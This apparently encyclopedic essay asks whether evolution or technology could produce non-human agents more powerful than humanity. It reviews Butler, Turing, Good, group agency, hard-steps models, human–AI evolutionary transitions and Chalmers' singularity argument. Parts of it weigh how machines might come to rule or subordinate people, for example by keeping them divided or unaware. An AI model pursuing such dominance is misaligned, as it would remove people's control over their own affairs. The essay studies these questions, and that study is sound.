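# Whether non-human entities more powerful than humanity could emerge from evolution or technology

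## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Humans are, as far as anyone knows, the most powerful agents on Earth. Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that people and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of mammals. They attribute this dominance to intelligence, especially the pooled intelligence of groups, since other animals are stronger and faster. The question is whether a non-human entity with a will of its own could become more powerful than humanity, and whether biological evolution, natural selection among machines, machine learning or some other technology could produce it.

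People have asked this question since shortly after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler raised it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler asked what would succeed humans in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building their own successors, machines that would one day keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, and said he expected machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity,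 including designing better machines. He wrote that human survival depended on building one early. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from him, but no one did.

### Power and volition

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against resistance. An agent can have this ability without using it. A government with a large army, for example, has power over its neighbours even in years when it doesn't use the army. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that an actor will carry out its own will despite opposition. Abizadeh (2021), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, objects that this leaves out what people achieve with the help of others, and proposes a formula that relates an agent, a type of outcome, the agents who assist and the agents who resist. Kolodny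 (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, describes this formula as a four-place grammar.

Whether an entity is more powerful than humanity depends on the type of outcome being compared, since a machine can be unbeatable at one thing and helpless at everything else. It also depends on who is helping the entity. In Butler's letter to The Press, the machines rule, but people still feed them, repair them and build their offspring, and Butler concedes that the machines would fare very badly if humans disappeared. Such an entity could get its way for centuries while people cooperated, then lose that power soon after they stopped.

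Power does not require open conflict either. An agent that decides which questions reach a vote, or that shapes what other people want, can get its way without meeting resistance. An entity could therefore prevail over people whose interests it harms without their noticing anything to resist.

Volition is choosing actions in pursuit of goals that the entity holds and keeps without being told to each time. The goals can come from any source, since humans got theirs from genes and upbringing and are still considered to have a will of their own. The definition doesn't require consciousness, because an entity might pursue a goal persistently whether or not it feels anything. Whether a machine or an ant colony does feel anything is a separate and harder question.

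Volition presupposes agency. An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as pursuing goals. This test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls this way of predicting the "intentional stance". List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, instead requires an intentional agent to have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in the light of both. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List treats predictability only as good evidence of agency, whereas Dennett thinks agency consists in it. The difference matters most for a machine whose inner workings nobody can read, because an observer then has little except prediction to go on.

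Volition requires goals that persist between instructions, and some agents have very little of it. A car's navigation program, for example, replans after every wrong turn to reach the driver's destination, and an observer can predict its behavior well from that goal. But the program has the goal only until the trip ends or the driver cancels it.

### Three thresholds

"More powerful than humans" can mean at least three things. An entity may have more power than any one human, a condition easily met by a tiger in a locked room or any large company in the market. It may have more power than the strongest state, with its army, its taxes and the labour of its citizens. Or it may be more powerful than humanity, which requires being able to prevail over humans acting together when the two conflict.

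That standard is severe because, in terms of Abizadeh's formula, it counts every human being as resisting and none as assisting. An artificial system that needed human technicians to keep its power stations running would not meet it, however clever the system was. But humans have never all acted together, so an entity could fall well short of the standard and still rule in practice by keeping people divided, dependent on its services, or unaware of what it was doing.

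Being more intelligent than humans is different from being more powerful than them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) distinguish "superintelligent" AI, which has much more intellectual capacity than humans, from "superpowerful" AI, which has much more capacity to change the world. They join the two terms with "and/or", so a system may be one without being the other. For example, a superintelligent program on an isolated computer would have almost no power if nobody read its answers, while a crude automatic system that controlled a nuclear arsenal would have great destructive power and hardly any intelligence. Baum and colleagues do not say whether "superpowerful" means more powerful than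 one person, one state or all of humanity. The claim that AI could become superpowerful is much stronger if the comparison is with all of humanity than if it is with one person.

### Hard cases

A pandemic virus can kill millions of people and shut down whole economies despite the efforts of every health ministry in the world, a greater effect than most armies have. But a virus particle doesn't represent its surroundings or have preferences about them, so it fails List's conditions. List gives volcanoes, the solar system and the atmosphere as examples of things better explained by physical causes than by goals. Viruses can be explained the same way, and epidemiologists predict their spread from transmission rates and contact patterns. Biologists sometimes write of a virus's "strategy", meaning that some variants leave more copies than others. If a virus killed everyone, nothing with a will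 would have replaced humanity.

A chess engine has great skill but little power. It beats every human, and it would still win if all of them consulted on each move. Within the game it is a very good agent, since the best way to predict its next move is to assume that it is trying to win. But it controls only the results of chess games, and anyone can stop it by closing the program. Even vastly superhuman ability in one domain therefore tells us little about power in general. A wider range of abilities would count for more, though how much more is an empirical question.

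A group may have volition as well as an individual. An insect colony is a plausible agent whose members are all much simpler than the whole. Honeybees find food, defend their nest and choose new homes without any bee in charge, and for some purposes an observer who supposes that the colony has goals can predict its behavior better than that of a single bee. Colonies have little power over people, who keep bees in hives and take their honey, but they give a reason to consider that powerful agents might not have one body and one brain.

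The word "non-human" is also hard to apply to our distant descendants. Baum and colleagues point out that over long periods the descendants of present-day people are likely to become another species through genetic drift, and that people may also engineer new species or robots able to carry civilization on. They count any civilization that traces back to the present human population as "human civilization", including one made up of robots. That definition suits a study of the far future, but it would remove half of the question here, because machines that had overthrown their makers would count as a continuation of human civilization.

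A more useful question is whether the successors ever share the world with *Homo sapiens*. If a whole population changes slowly over a million years, its descendants are non-human in the biologist's sense, but they never live alongside humans they could overpower. If instead a branch splits off through natural isolation or genetic engineering and lives alongside unmodified people, the power of the two groups can be compared, and the new branch could be a non-human entity more powerful than humanity.

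### Corporations and states

Corporations and states, which already exist, are the most serious candidates for powerful non-human agents. They own property, sign agreements, outlive all their founders and can do things that no person could do alone. Whether they are agents in their own right is disputed. The best-known case that they are is *Group Agency* (2011), by List and the philosopher Philip Pettit. *Group Agency* argues that group agents are real and irreducible to their members, but also that explanations of the social world must be given in terms of individuals. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the book's main philosophical interest in the tension between those two claims.

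List argues that there is provisional reason to believe that certain organised groups are agents. Social scientists cannot make sense of what these groups do without treating them as agents, and when explaining a thing's behaviour requires crediting it with a property, that is provisional reason to believe it has the property. Economists treat firms as rational decision-makers, for example, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested calculator better than any human being does. The argument does not cover pedestrians who happen to be on the same street or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, because each person still decides individually.

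Voting poses a problem for the sceptical reply that a company's decisions are just its directors' decisions. Suppose a board of three will build a plant only if it is safe, affordable and lawful, and the directors judge as follows.

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Lawful? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
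| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts all three conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To act coherently, the board needs a rule. If the rule is to vote on the conditions and accept whatever follows, the company builds a plant that no director wants. The company's position still depends on its directors' opinions taken together, but it cannot be worked out from their opinions on that one issue. List and Pettit call a group's attitudes irreducible in this sense, and formal results, some of them theirs, show that the problem extends beyond this example.

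Critics such as Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, answer that the realist view overlooks how the people in a group interact strategically. On the board, for example, Director A can foresee the result and stop the plant by voting that it is unsafe. To explain that outcome, we have to look at Director A rather than at the company's beliefs. The critics also have some empirical support. *Accounting for groups* examines how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgements, and finds that the board departed from each of List and Pettit's axioms in ways that the conduct of individuals readily explains. It concludes that some apparent group agents are reducible, and that group agency may be several phenomena rather than one. More recently, Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, sets List and Pettit against the psychologist Michael Tomasello's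 evolutionary account of how individuals coordinate their intentions.

These objections weaken the claim that group agents are indispensable to explanation, but they are less of a problem for the claim that such groups are agents in the predictive sense. A person is still an agent even though a biologist can in principle explain their behaviour neuron by neuron. If an observer predicts a state's behaviour well by supposing that it wants to keep its territory, and this goal persists through several changes of government, then the state has agency and a fair measure of volition.

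Do corporations and states already answer the question, then? They answer the easier versions of it. They are agents distinct from any human being, and they have more power than any human being. The strongest of them sets the second threshold. None of them can cross the third, because a group agent acts only when some of its members act. If all of humanity opposed a company, the company's own staff would be among its opponents, and it would have no one left to carry out its decisions. (In practice a state can rule millions of people who would all like it gone, so long as none of them dares to move first, but that is a failure to act together.)

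Artificial systems differ on this point. Humans make up group agents but only create AI systems, which List notes may need little or no human input once they are running. A corporation that replaced its staff with machines would not face the limit either. List expects the boundaries between biological, electronic and social agents to blur.

### Natural selection and machine learning

Some process would have to produce the successors Butler described. Modern discussion focuses mostly on two, because both can produce complicated, working things that nobody designed in detail.

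Natural selection is the change that occurs in a population when individuals differ from one another, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and the differences in reproductive success are heritable. Heritable here means that parents who leave many offspring tend to have offspring who do the same. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these three conditions in 1970, and Boudry and Friederich quote them. Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves per generation.

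Small differences in fitness compound quickly. Suppose one individual in a hundred carries a variant, carriers leave 10 percent more offspring than the rest, and their offspring always inherit it. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. After *n* generations it is 1.1ⁿ/99, which passes 99 to 1 at the ninety-seventh generation. The variant has then gone from rare to nearly universal without anyone choosing it.

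The three conditions don't require genes or living tissue, and Darwin applied the idea to languages. The conditions do exclude some things that look like evolution. Most computer viruses copy themselves, and some spread further than others, but the copies are exact, so selection has no new variation to act on. It doesn't matter why some variants leave more copies, so a farmer who breeds only from the calmest cows meets the conditions just as a cold winter does. Butler made a similar point when he wrote that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. Much depends on whether people would keep choosing which machines get made.

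Machine learning automatically adjusts a program so that it scores better on an objective. In most current AI systems the program is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on numerical settings called parameters, often many billions of them. Training usually starts from random settings. The network makes a guess, such as the next word in a passage, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the guess was. The training software then calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter and η is a small number that sets the step size. After a very large number of steps, the guesses can become extremely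 good. Engineers train systems that act, such as game-playing programs or software agents, in a similar way, using a reward for success as the score.

Training a neural network does resemble natural selection. Both processes keep what works and discard what fails, and both produce machinery that no engineer designed. Both also depend only on results. An animal that survives for an odd reason still survives, and a network that reaches the right answer by an unexpected route gets the same score as one that took the expected route.

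The differences between evolution and training are at least as important as the similarities. Selection acts on a population through births and deaths, while ordinary training adjusts a single network. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, but training uses slopes to find changes that should improve the network's score. People write the objective that defines this score and can rewrite it. Fitness has no author and is simply a matter of copies left behind, so natural selection favours whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce, while training favours survival only where it raises the score.

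Engineers sometimes use evolution to build technology. Evolutionary algorithms copy the best-scoring programs with random changes, discard the rest and repeat. List suggests that such methods might produce AI systems with no human designer. Evolution may also act on networks that are trained in the ordinary way. Training shapes each network, but companies and customers decide which networks to keep, copy and build on, and that selection may satisfy Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. Boudry and Friederich stress that this is an unusual sort of evolution, because engineers have some foresight, make large changes at once and borrow freely from rival designs.

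### Four questions in one

With the terms fixed, the original question comes apart into four:

1. Can an entity more powerful than humanity exist at all, or does something in physics or biology rule it out?
2. Would some actual process, whether biological evolution, selection among machines, machine learning or another technology, produce an entity with the abilities it would need?
3. Would that entity have goals of its own, which it kept without anyone telling it to?
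4. Would it gain power, to the point of prevailing over humans acting together?

Ability, goals, power and independence from people are separate properties, and an entity can have one without the next. A chess engine has superhuman ability of a narrow kind, but barely any lasting goals and no real power. Corporations and states have goals and considerable power, but still depend on people for every action they take. In his paper, Good argued mainly about ability. In his letter, Butler moved from the growth of machines to their supremacy and barely considered whether they would want it.

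The probability that all four answers are yes is the product of the four probabilities, each conditional on a yes to the questions before it. If each is 80 percent, the product is about 41 percent, and if each is 50 percent, it is about 6 percent. Moderate disagreement about each question can therefore produce a large disagreement about the overall probability.

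## Whether biological evolution could produce something more powerful than humans

Natural selection, an undirected process, has already produced one species that dominates the planet. A species more powerful than humans could arise on Earth while humans are still here, on Earth after they have died out, or on another planet. The likelihood of each depends on how readily evolution produces an animal that can build a technological civilization, and biologists have disagreed about that for decades.

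### How repeatable human intelligence is

Different lineages sometimes evolve the same trait independently, which biologists call convergence. Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times, so they evidently don't require unusual luck. Several ingredients of human intelligence are widespread too. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites tool use in crows and octopuses, and gaze-following in wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes. The octopus is the most telling case because its last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny and quite unintelligent marine worm, so its intelligence must have evolved separately from ours.

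Other biologists stress contingency, the dependence of evolution on accidents that would probably not happen the same way twice. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) recounts a debate in which the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that out of roughly 50 billion species on Earth, only humans evolved this kind of intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that many unlikely paths can add up to a likely outcome. If a million lineages each had an independent one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63 percent. Both men had evidence only from Earth, where intelligence must have evolved for anyone to consider the question.

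*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) adds that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth all lack general intelligence, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence helps a lineage last. But a lineage can survive for billions of years without gaining power over anyone, and a powerful species could be short-lived.

### A rival species alongside humans

Even if human-like intelligence is likely to evolve, it evolves slowly. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 200,000 years ago, several million years after its ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If some animal lineage would develop language and technology once every ten million years when left alone by people, which is a generous assumption, the chance of this happening in the next thousand years would be about one in 10,000. In that time, humans could change themselves and their tools far more than natural selection could change any wild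 animal. Only microbes evolve fast enough to threaten people within a lifetime, and they have no will.

Humans would also hinder any species evolving toward human-level intelligence, since it would have to compete with them for land and food long before it could match them. Ecologists use the term "priority effect" for similar cases, in which the species that arrives first keeps later ones out. For example, the first bacteria to release oxygen by photosynthesis may have outcompeted other potential oxygen producers before those had fully evolved the ability.

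Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that humans then "pulled up the ladder" by driving the others to extinction. Researchers still dispute whether modern humans did this to the Neanderthals. If dominant species do suppress their rivals, a new animal rival is even less likely to evolve while humans remain, but the absence of rivals today is poor evidence that human-like intelligence is hard to evolve.

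### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a way to judge from timing alone how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and by estimates that became standard in the 1990s, the brightening Sun will end complex life here in roughly another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars have no obvious connection, so it is odd that their timescales are so close.

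Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. If it usually took much less time than a star lasts, it should have appeared early in Earth's history. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence. The remaining possibility is that it usually takes far longer. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, and observers could only find themselves on the few that do, where it tends to arrive late.

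A hard step is an evolutionary event so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares it to throwing two sixes in a row, which takes 42 throws on average and so is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen. Suppose intelligence requires *n* hard steps, in a fixed order, within a habitable window of length *T*. Let λᵢ be the chance per unit of time of step *i* once the previous step is complete. Because every λᵢ is tiny, the probability of any particular timetable is nearly proportional to λ₁λ₂…λₙ, whatever its dates. All timetables that fit inside the window are therefore about equally likely, and the probability of completing every step is about λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!.

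On the planets that succeed, the steps are spread across the window like *n* points placed at random on a line of length *T*. They divide the window into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1), and the last gap is the time left after the final step. These averages don't depend on how hard each step is, so on successful planets a step with an expected wait of a hundred trillion years takes no longer, on average, than one with an expected wait of a hundred billion.

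With a window of 5.5 billion years and one billion left, *n* + 1 is 5.5, so there were four or five hard steps. Carter originally proposed one or two because he expected Earth to stay habitable for about five billion more years. He later raised the number to five or six. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans.

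The estimated number of steps depends heavily on which gap is used to calculate it. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives 3.9 steps based on a window of 5.4 billion years with 1.1 billion left, but 12.5 when the same formula is applied to the gap of about 0.4 billion years before life first appeared. Individual gaps vary by about as much as their average length, so one planet's history cannot determine the number.

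Newer climate models also predict more time for complex life. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) concludes that complex life may last nearly twice as long as researchers had thought. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) puts the limit for plants at up to 1.84 billion years from now. If 1.8 billion years are left, the window is 6.3 billion years and *n* falls to two or three.

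Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead ask how improbable the steps were. They assume almost nothing about how long each step should take, giving every order of magnitude of waiting time the same probability. They then update on when life, complex cells, sex and intelligence originated. The update lowers the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligent life from 18 percent to less than 0.3 percent.

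Much of this result comes from the starting assumptions, which allow waits of up to ten billion billion years. The dates can rule out very fast steps but not very slow ones, since observers would see a completed history however unlikely it was. Some philosophers also hold that our existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist, a principle called the self-indication assumption. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that this assumption would reverse their conclusion, but point out that it has strange consequences, such as making us almost certain, before anyone looks at the universe, that it is huge or infinite.

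### Late oxygen and lost lineages

Mills and colleagues challenge the premise that humans arrived late. Carter assumed that Earth had been suitable for humans from the start, but humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88 percent. Oxygen permanently reached such levels only around 400 million years ago. If the window for humans opened then and closes a billion years from now, they arrived less than a third of the way through it. On this view, each of the later candidate steps had its own window and occurred reasonably soon after it opened.

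Carter had already considered this objection. Oxygen came from living things, so its rise may have required a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had begun to release oxygen, the rise may have been only a matter of time, and that photosynthesis need not have been a fluke. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that two late transitions couldn't happen until the air had enough oxygen, they still found over 60 percent of the probability on transition rates that gave intelligent life less than a one-in-a-trillion chance. The oxygen explanation therefore removes the need for hard steps but doesn't rule them out, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

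They also question whether the candidate steps really happened only once. The first lineage to take a step could have prevented others from repeating it, and any lineages that did repeat it could have gone extinct. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic machinery from a bacterium, independently of the much older event that led to plants. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice. Even an industrial civilization tens or hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no clear trace, though there is no sign that one existed.

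Telescopes may eventually help decide between the two models. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

### After humans, and elsewhere

If humans died out but most other animals survived, evolution could build on existing complex cells, animals, large brains and an oxygen-rich atmosphere, with a billion years or more left. Whether a successor is likely depends on whether the last step, from clever animals to a technological species, was a hard one, meaning that its expected wait is longer than Earth's whole habitable lifetime. A successor is likely if the hard steps all came earlier, but unlikely if the last step was hard.

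*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) argues that human abilities were hard to evolve, and that the two real obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something that can read it, and the reader depends on the code, so the two have to emerge together. Every animal has inherited the genetic code, but only humans have developed symbolic language. If this argument is right, tool use in crows tells us little about whether crows could ever replace us. However, it rests on a mathematical conjecture, not on a measured rate. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilization after human extinction at more than 50 percent. Such a species would have no humans left to overpower, though it might become more powerful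 than humanity ever was.

Estimates of how often intelligence evolves on other planets differ enormously. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) assumes that life on any habitable planet eventually produces industrial intelligence, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think we may be alone in the observable universe.

Hanson and colleagues use the hard-steps model to reach a third position. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *T* grows as *Tⁿ*, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future, on planets around small stars, which last far longer than the Sun. Humans then look strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that some civilizations expand quickly and leave no room for later ones, a priority effect on a cosmic scale. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent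 of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

A civilization that could travel between galaxies would very probably be able to defeat humanity. But the estimate depends on treating humanity's date as typical of the dates at which expanding civilizations begin. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues favour a simpler explanation for our earliness, which is that planets around small stars may be unsuitable for complex life.

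### Larger individuals from smaller ones

Evolution can also produce something more capable by joining existing organisms together. Genes combined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and insects formed colonies. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry classed such events as major transitions, along with new forms of inheritance such as language. In most of these transitions, things that had reproduced separately became parts of a new individual. The new individual can do things that its parts could not, and the parts lose much of their independence. A more powerful entity could therefore arise from humans without another species catching up with them.

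Natural selection can only improve a group as a unit if the group already reproduces. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside conditions can impose group reproduction, and illustrates this with an experiment on bacteria. The experimenters filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used each one to seed two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mix, both kinds survived. The experimenters' rule had made the communities evolve as units, despite the green cells' faster growth.

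Rainey argues that a social rule could do the same to people. If every child received an AI system copied from those of its parents, each pair of person and AI would have offspring that resembled it, and selection could act on the pairs. Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises their proposal that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual, with humans supplying energy and reproduction and AI serving as the informational hub. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. The institute calls the idea speculative.

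In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey argues that a lineage can generate a new partner from within itself. Some cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils, for example, began as an animal's own cells and now spread from host to host as independently evolving lineages. The complex cell came from a merger of two independent lineages, and Rainey argues that a similar transition need not be ruled out for humans and AI just because humans made AI. He describes three routes for humans and AI.

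| Route | How it would work | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Lasting systems shape which people thrive and have children | The human–AI pairing has no offspring of its own |
| Replicating AI | AI lineages reproduce, vary and form partnerships with people | AI that reproduces independently, with its success tied to its partners' |
| Inherited AI | Children receive AI systems derived from their parents' | A stable rule for passing the systems on |

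Current language models fit the first route because companies retrain and update them, and they don't reproduce independently. Families hand down devices, accounts and settings, but not reliably enough for selection to act on the combination.

The third route would be slow because human generations are long. In the earlier example of natural selection, a variant with a 10 percent advantage took 97 generations to become nearly universal, or about 2,400 years at 25 years per generation. Businesses might reach the same result sooner. Rainey suggests that if AI held a firm's routines and knowledge, and could be copied to a new site and recruit new staff, firms would have descendants that resembled them, and that competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably.

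If humans and AI became parts of a single entity, humans might not be in charge of it. The complex cell formed from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI.

This would also remove the limit that applies to companies and states, whose members could in principle all refuse to cooperate. Mitochondria can't leave the cell, and people who could no longer live or raise children outside a human–AI composite could do little to resist it. It is less clear whether the composite would have a will of its own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a group can evolve as a unit without thinking as one. Shi distinguishes five levels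 of human–AI integration. The first two are already common, but the fifth, in which the person and the AI jointly maintain and revise the same memories and goals, is "not established".

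## The argument from human evolution to machines abler than humans

Even if evolution never produces another species as intelligent as humans, engineers may be able to repeat what it did. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the best-known version of this argument. Its steps are:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do this without foresight, engineers can produce AI of human level.
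3. Engineers who have produced human-level AI can extend their method to produce AI more intelligent than any human.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers defines human level as at least as intelligent as an average person. He adds a further step, the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines until the best of them is as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. A blogger at Rationally Speaking (2009) who had heard an earlier version as a talk complained that Chalmers would not define any of these levels, but the published paper does. Chalmers also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so his conclusion holds even if, as the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued, a machine could imitate a person perfectly and still understand nothing.

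A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. A nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or a general loss of interest in building AI could each do this. Chalmers applies the word only to things that keep people from using their abilities, because counting everything that prevents superior AI would make the conclusion trivially true. If engineers turn out to lack the ability, the argument has failed. The conclusion is therefore mainly about what people can do, and Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was that they, or their machines, would choose not to create such AI.

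Hardly any biologist would dispute that evolution produced human intelligence. Rejecting that step requires believing that God intervened, or that a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for a form strong enough to block the argument. The inference that engineers could therefore do what evolution did is more doubtful.

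### Whether engineers can match evolution

Engineers might match evolution by rerunning it on a computer. They might also find a faster method. The argument for this is that a problem solved by blind search can't be extremely hard. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines both possibilities.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to re-run evolution, starting with the number of neurons in living animals. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover all other animals. To simulate these 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution within one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations for each second of the neuron's activity. An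 electrically realistic model needs 1.2 million, and a more detailed one needs up to 10,000 times that. Shulman and Bostrom arrive at a total of between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, though their own inputs put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.

The most powerful supercomputer they knew of reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were then improving tenfold every 6.7 years. Another century at that rate would multiply the supercomputer's figure by about 10¹⁵, which would bring it only to the bottom of the range.

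Engineers could skip much of evolution's work. They don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell or repeat the long contest between immune systems and parasites. Natural selection also often works against intelligence, because a larger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom say that these shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, and that they have no good way of telling which. Simulating a realistic world for the animals to live in would require more computation. They doubt that the reduction would be large enough.

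In practice, engineers instead trained neural networks largely on text and images that people had already made, so the networks began with the products of human intelligence and didn't have to repeat its history. That leaves the more general argument that a problem solved by blind search can't be extremely hard. That argument requires some confidence in engineers' ingenuity. Shulman and Bostrom point out that something other than evolution must support this confidence, and someone who had enough of it wouldn't need to appeal to evolution.

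### What our own existence tells us

Both versions also assume that human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Its evolution on Earth is weak evidence for this, because even if such intelligence almost never evolves, anyone asking the question would live on a planet where it did.

Suppose a universe contains 1,000 planets with life. Every one of them produces a civilization if the Easy hypothesis is true, but only one does if the Hard hypothesis is true. All civilizations are the same size, and we think the two hypotheses are equally likely before looking at any evidence.

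If an explorer from elsewhere picked a planet at random and found a civilization there, that would be strong evidence for Easy. The explorer would be certain to find one if Easy is true, but would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance if Hard is true. But a planet's inhabitants will find a civilization on their own planet whichever hypothesis is true, and philosophers disagree about what they should infer from that.

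Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the observers who actually exist. Every observer lives on a successful planet under both Easy and Hard, so living on one tells them nothing about which hypothesis is true. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, Easy becomes 1,000 times as likely as Hard because it has 1,000 times as many observers.

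| Who is reasoning | Weight on Easy | Weight on Hard | Probability of Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside explorer | 1 | 1/1,000 | 99.9% |
| Inhabitant, self-sampling | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Inhabitant, self-indication | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

The argument from evolution therefore survives under the self-indication assumption, but almost regardless of what biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom consider a version of Hard in which only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds. Anyone who accepts the assumption would still think this version very unlikely even if all the other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one.

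Under the self-sampling assumption, observers need evidence that their own existence did not guarantee. A civilization's existence guarantees intelligence among its ancestors, but not in other branches of life. Suppose every civilization would find clever animals outside its own ancestry if Easy is true, but only one in ten would if Hard is true. Finding such animals then raises the probability of Easy from 50 percent to 91 percent. On Earth, such animals include elephants, crows and octopuses.

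This evidence has gaps. A crow's brain, like a chess engine, may work in a way that can't be scaled up to general intelligence. Octopuses, crows and humans also inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and evolving a nervous system may have taken extraordinary luck.

But engineers don't have to repeat every lucky event in evolution. If the luck was in the origin of life or of complex cells, it doesn't affect how hard it is to build a thinking machine. Shulman and Bostrom apply Carter's model of hard steps and infer that probably at most one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Under this model, a long run of lucky accidents between an ape's brain and a human's is therefore unlikely, though one very hard step would be enough to make human intelligence rare.

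### Copying a brain

Engineers might also reach human level by emulating a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it and that the result would count as AI. Engineers wouldn't need a theory of intelligence to do this, just as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. This route also avoids the problem about planets, because there are now billions of human brains to copy, however lucky their evolution was.

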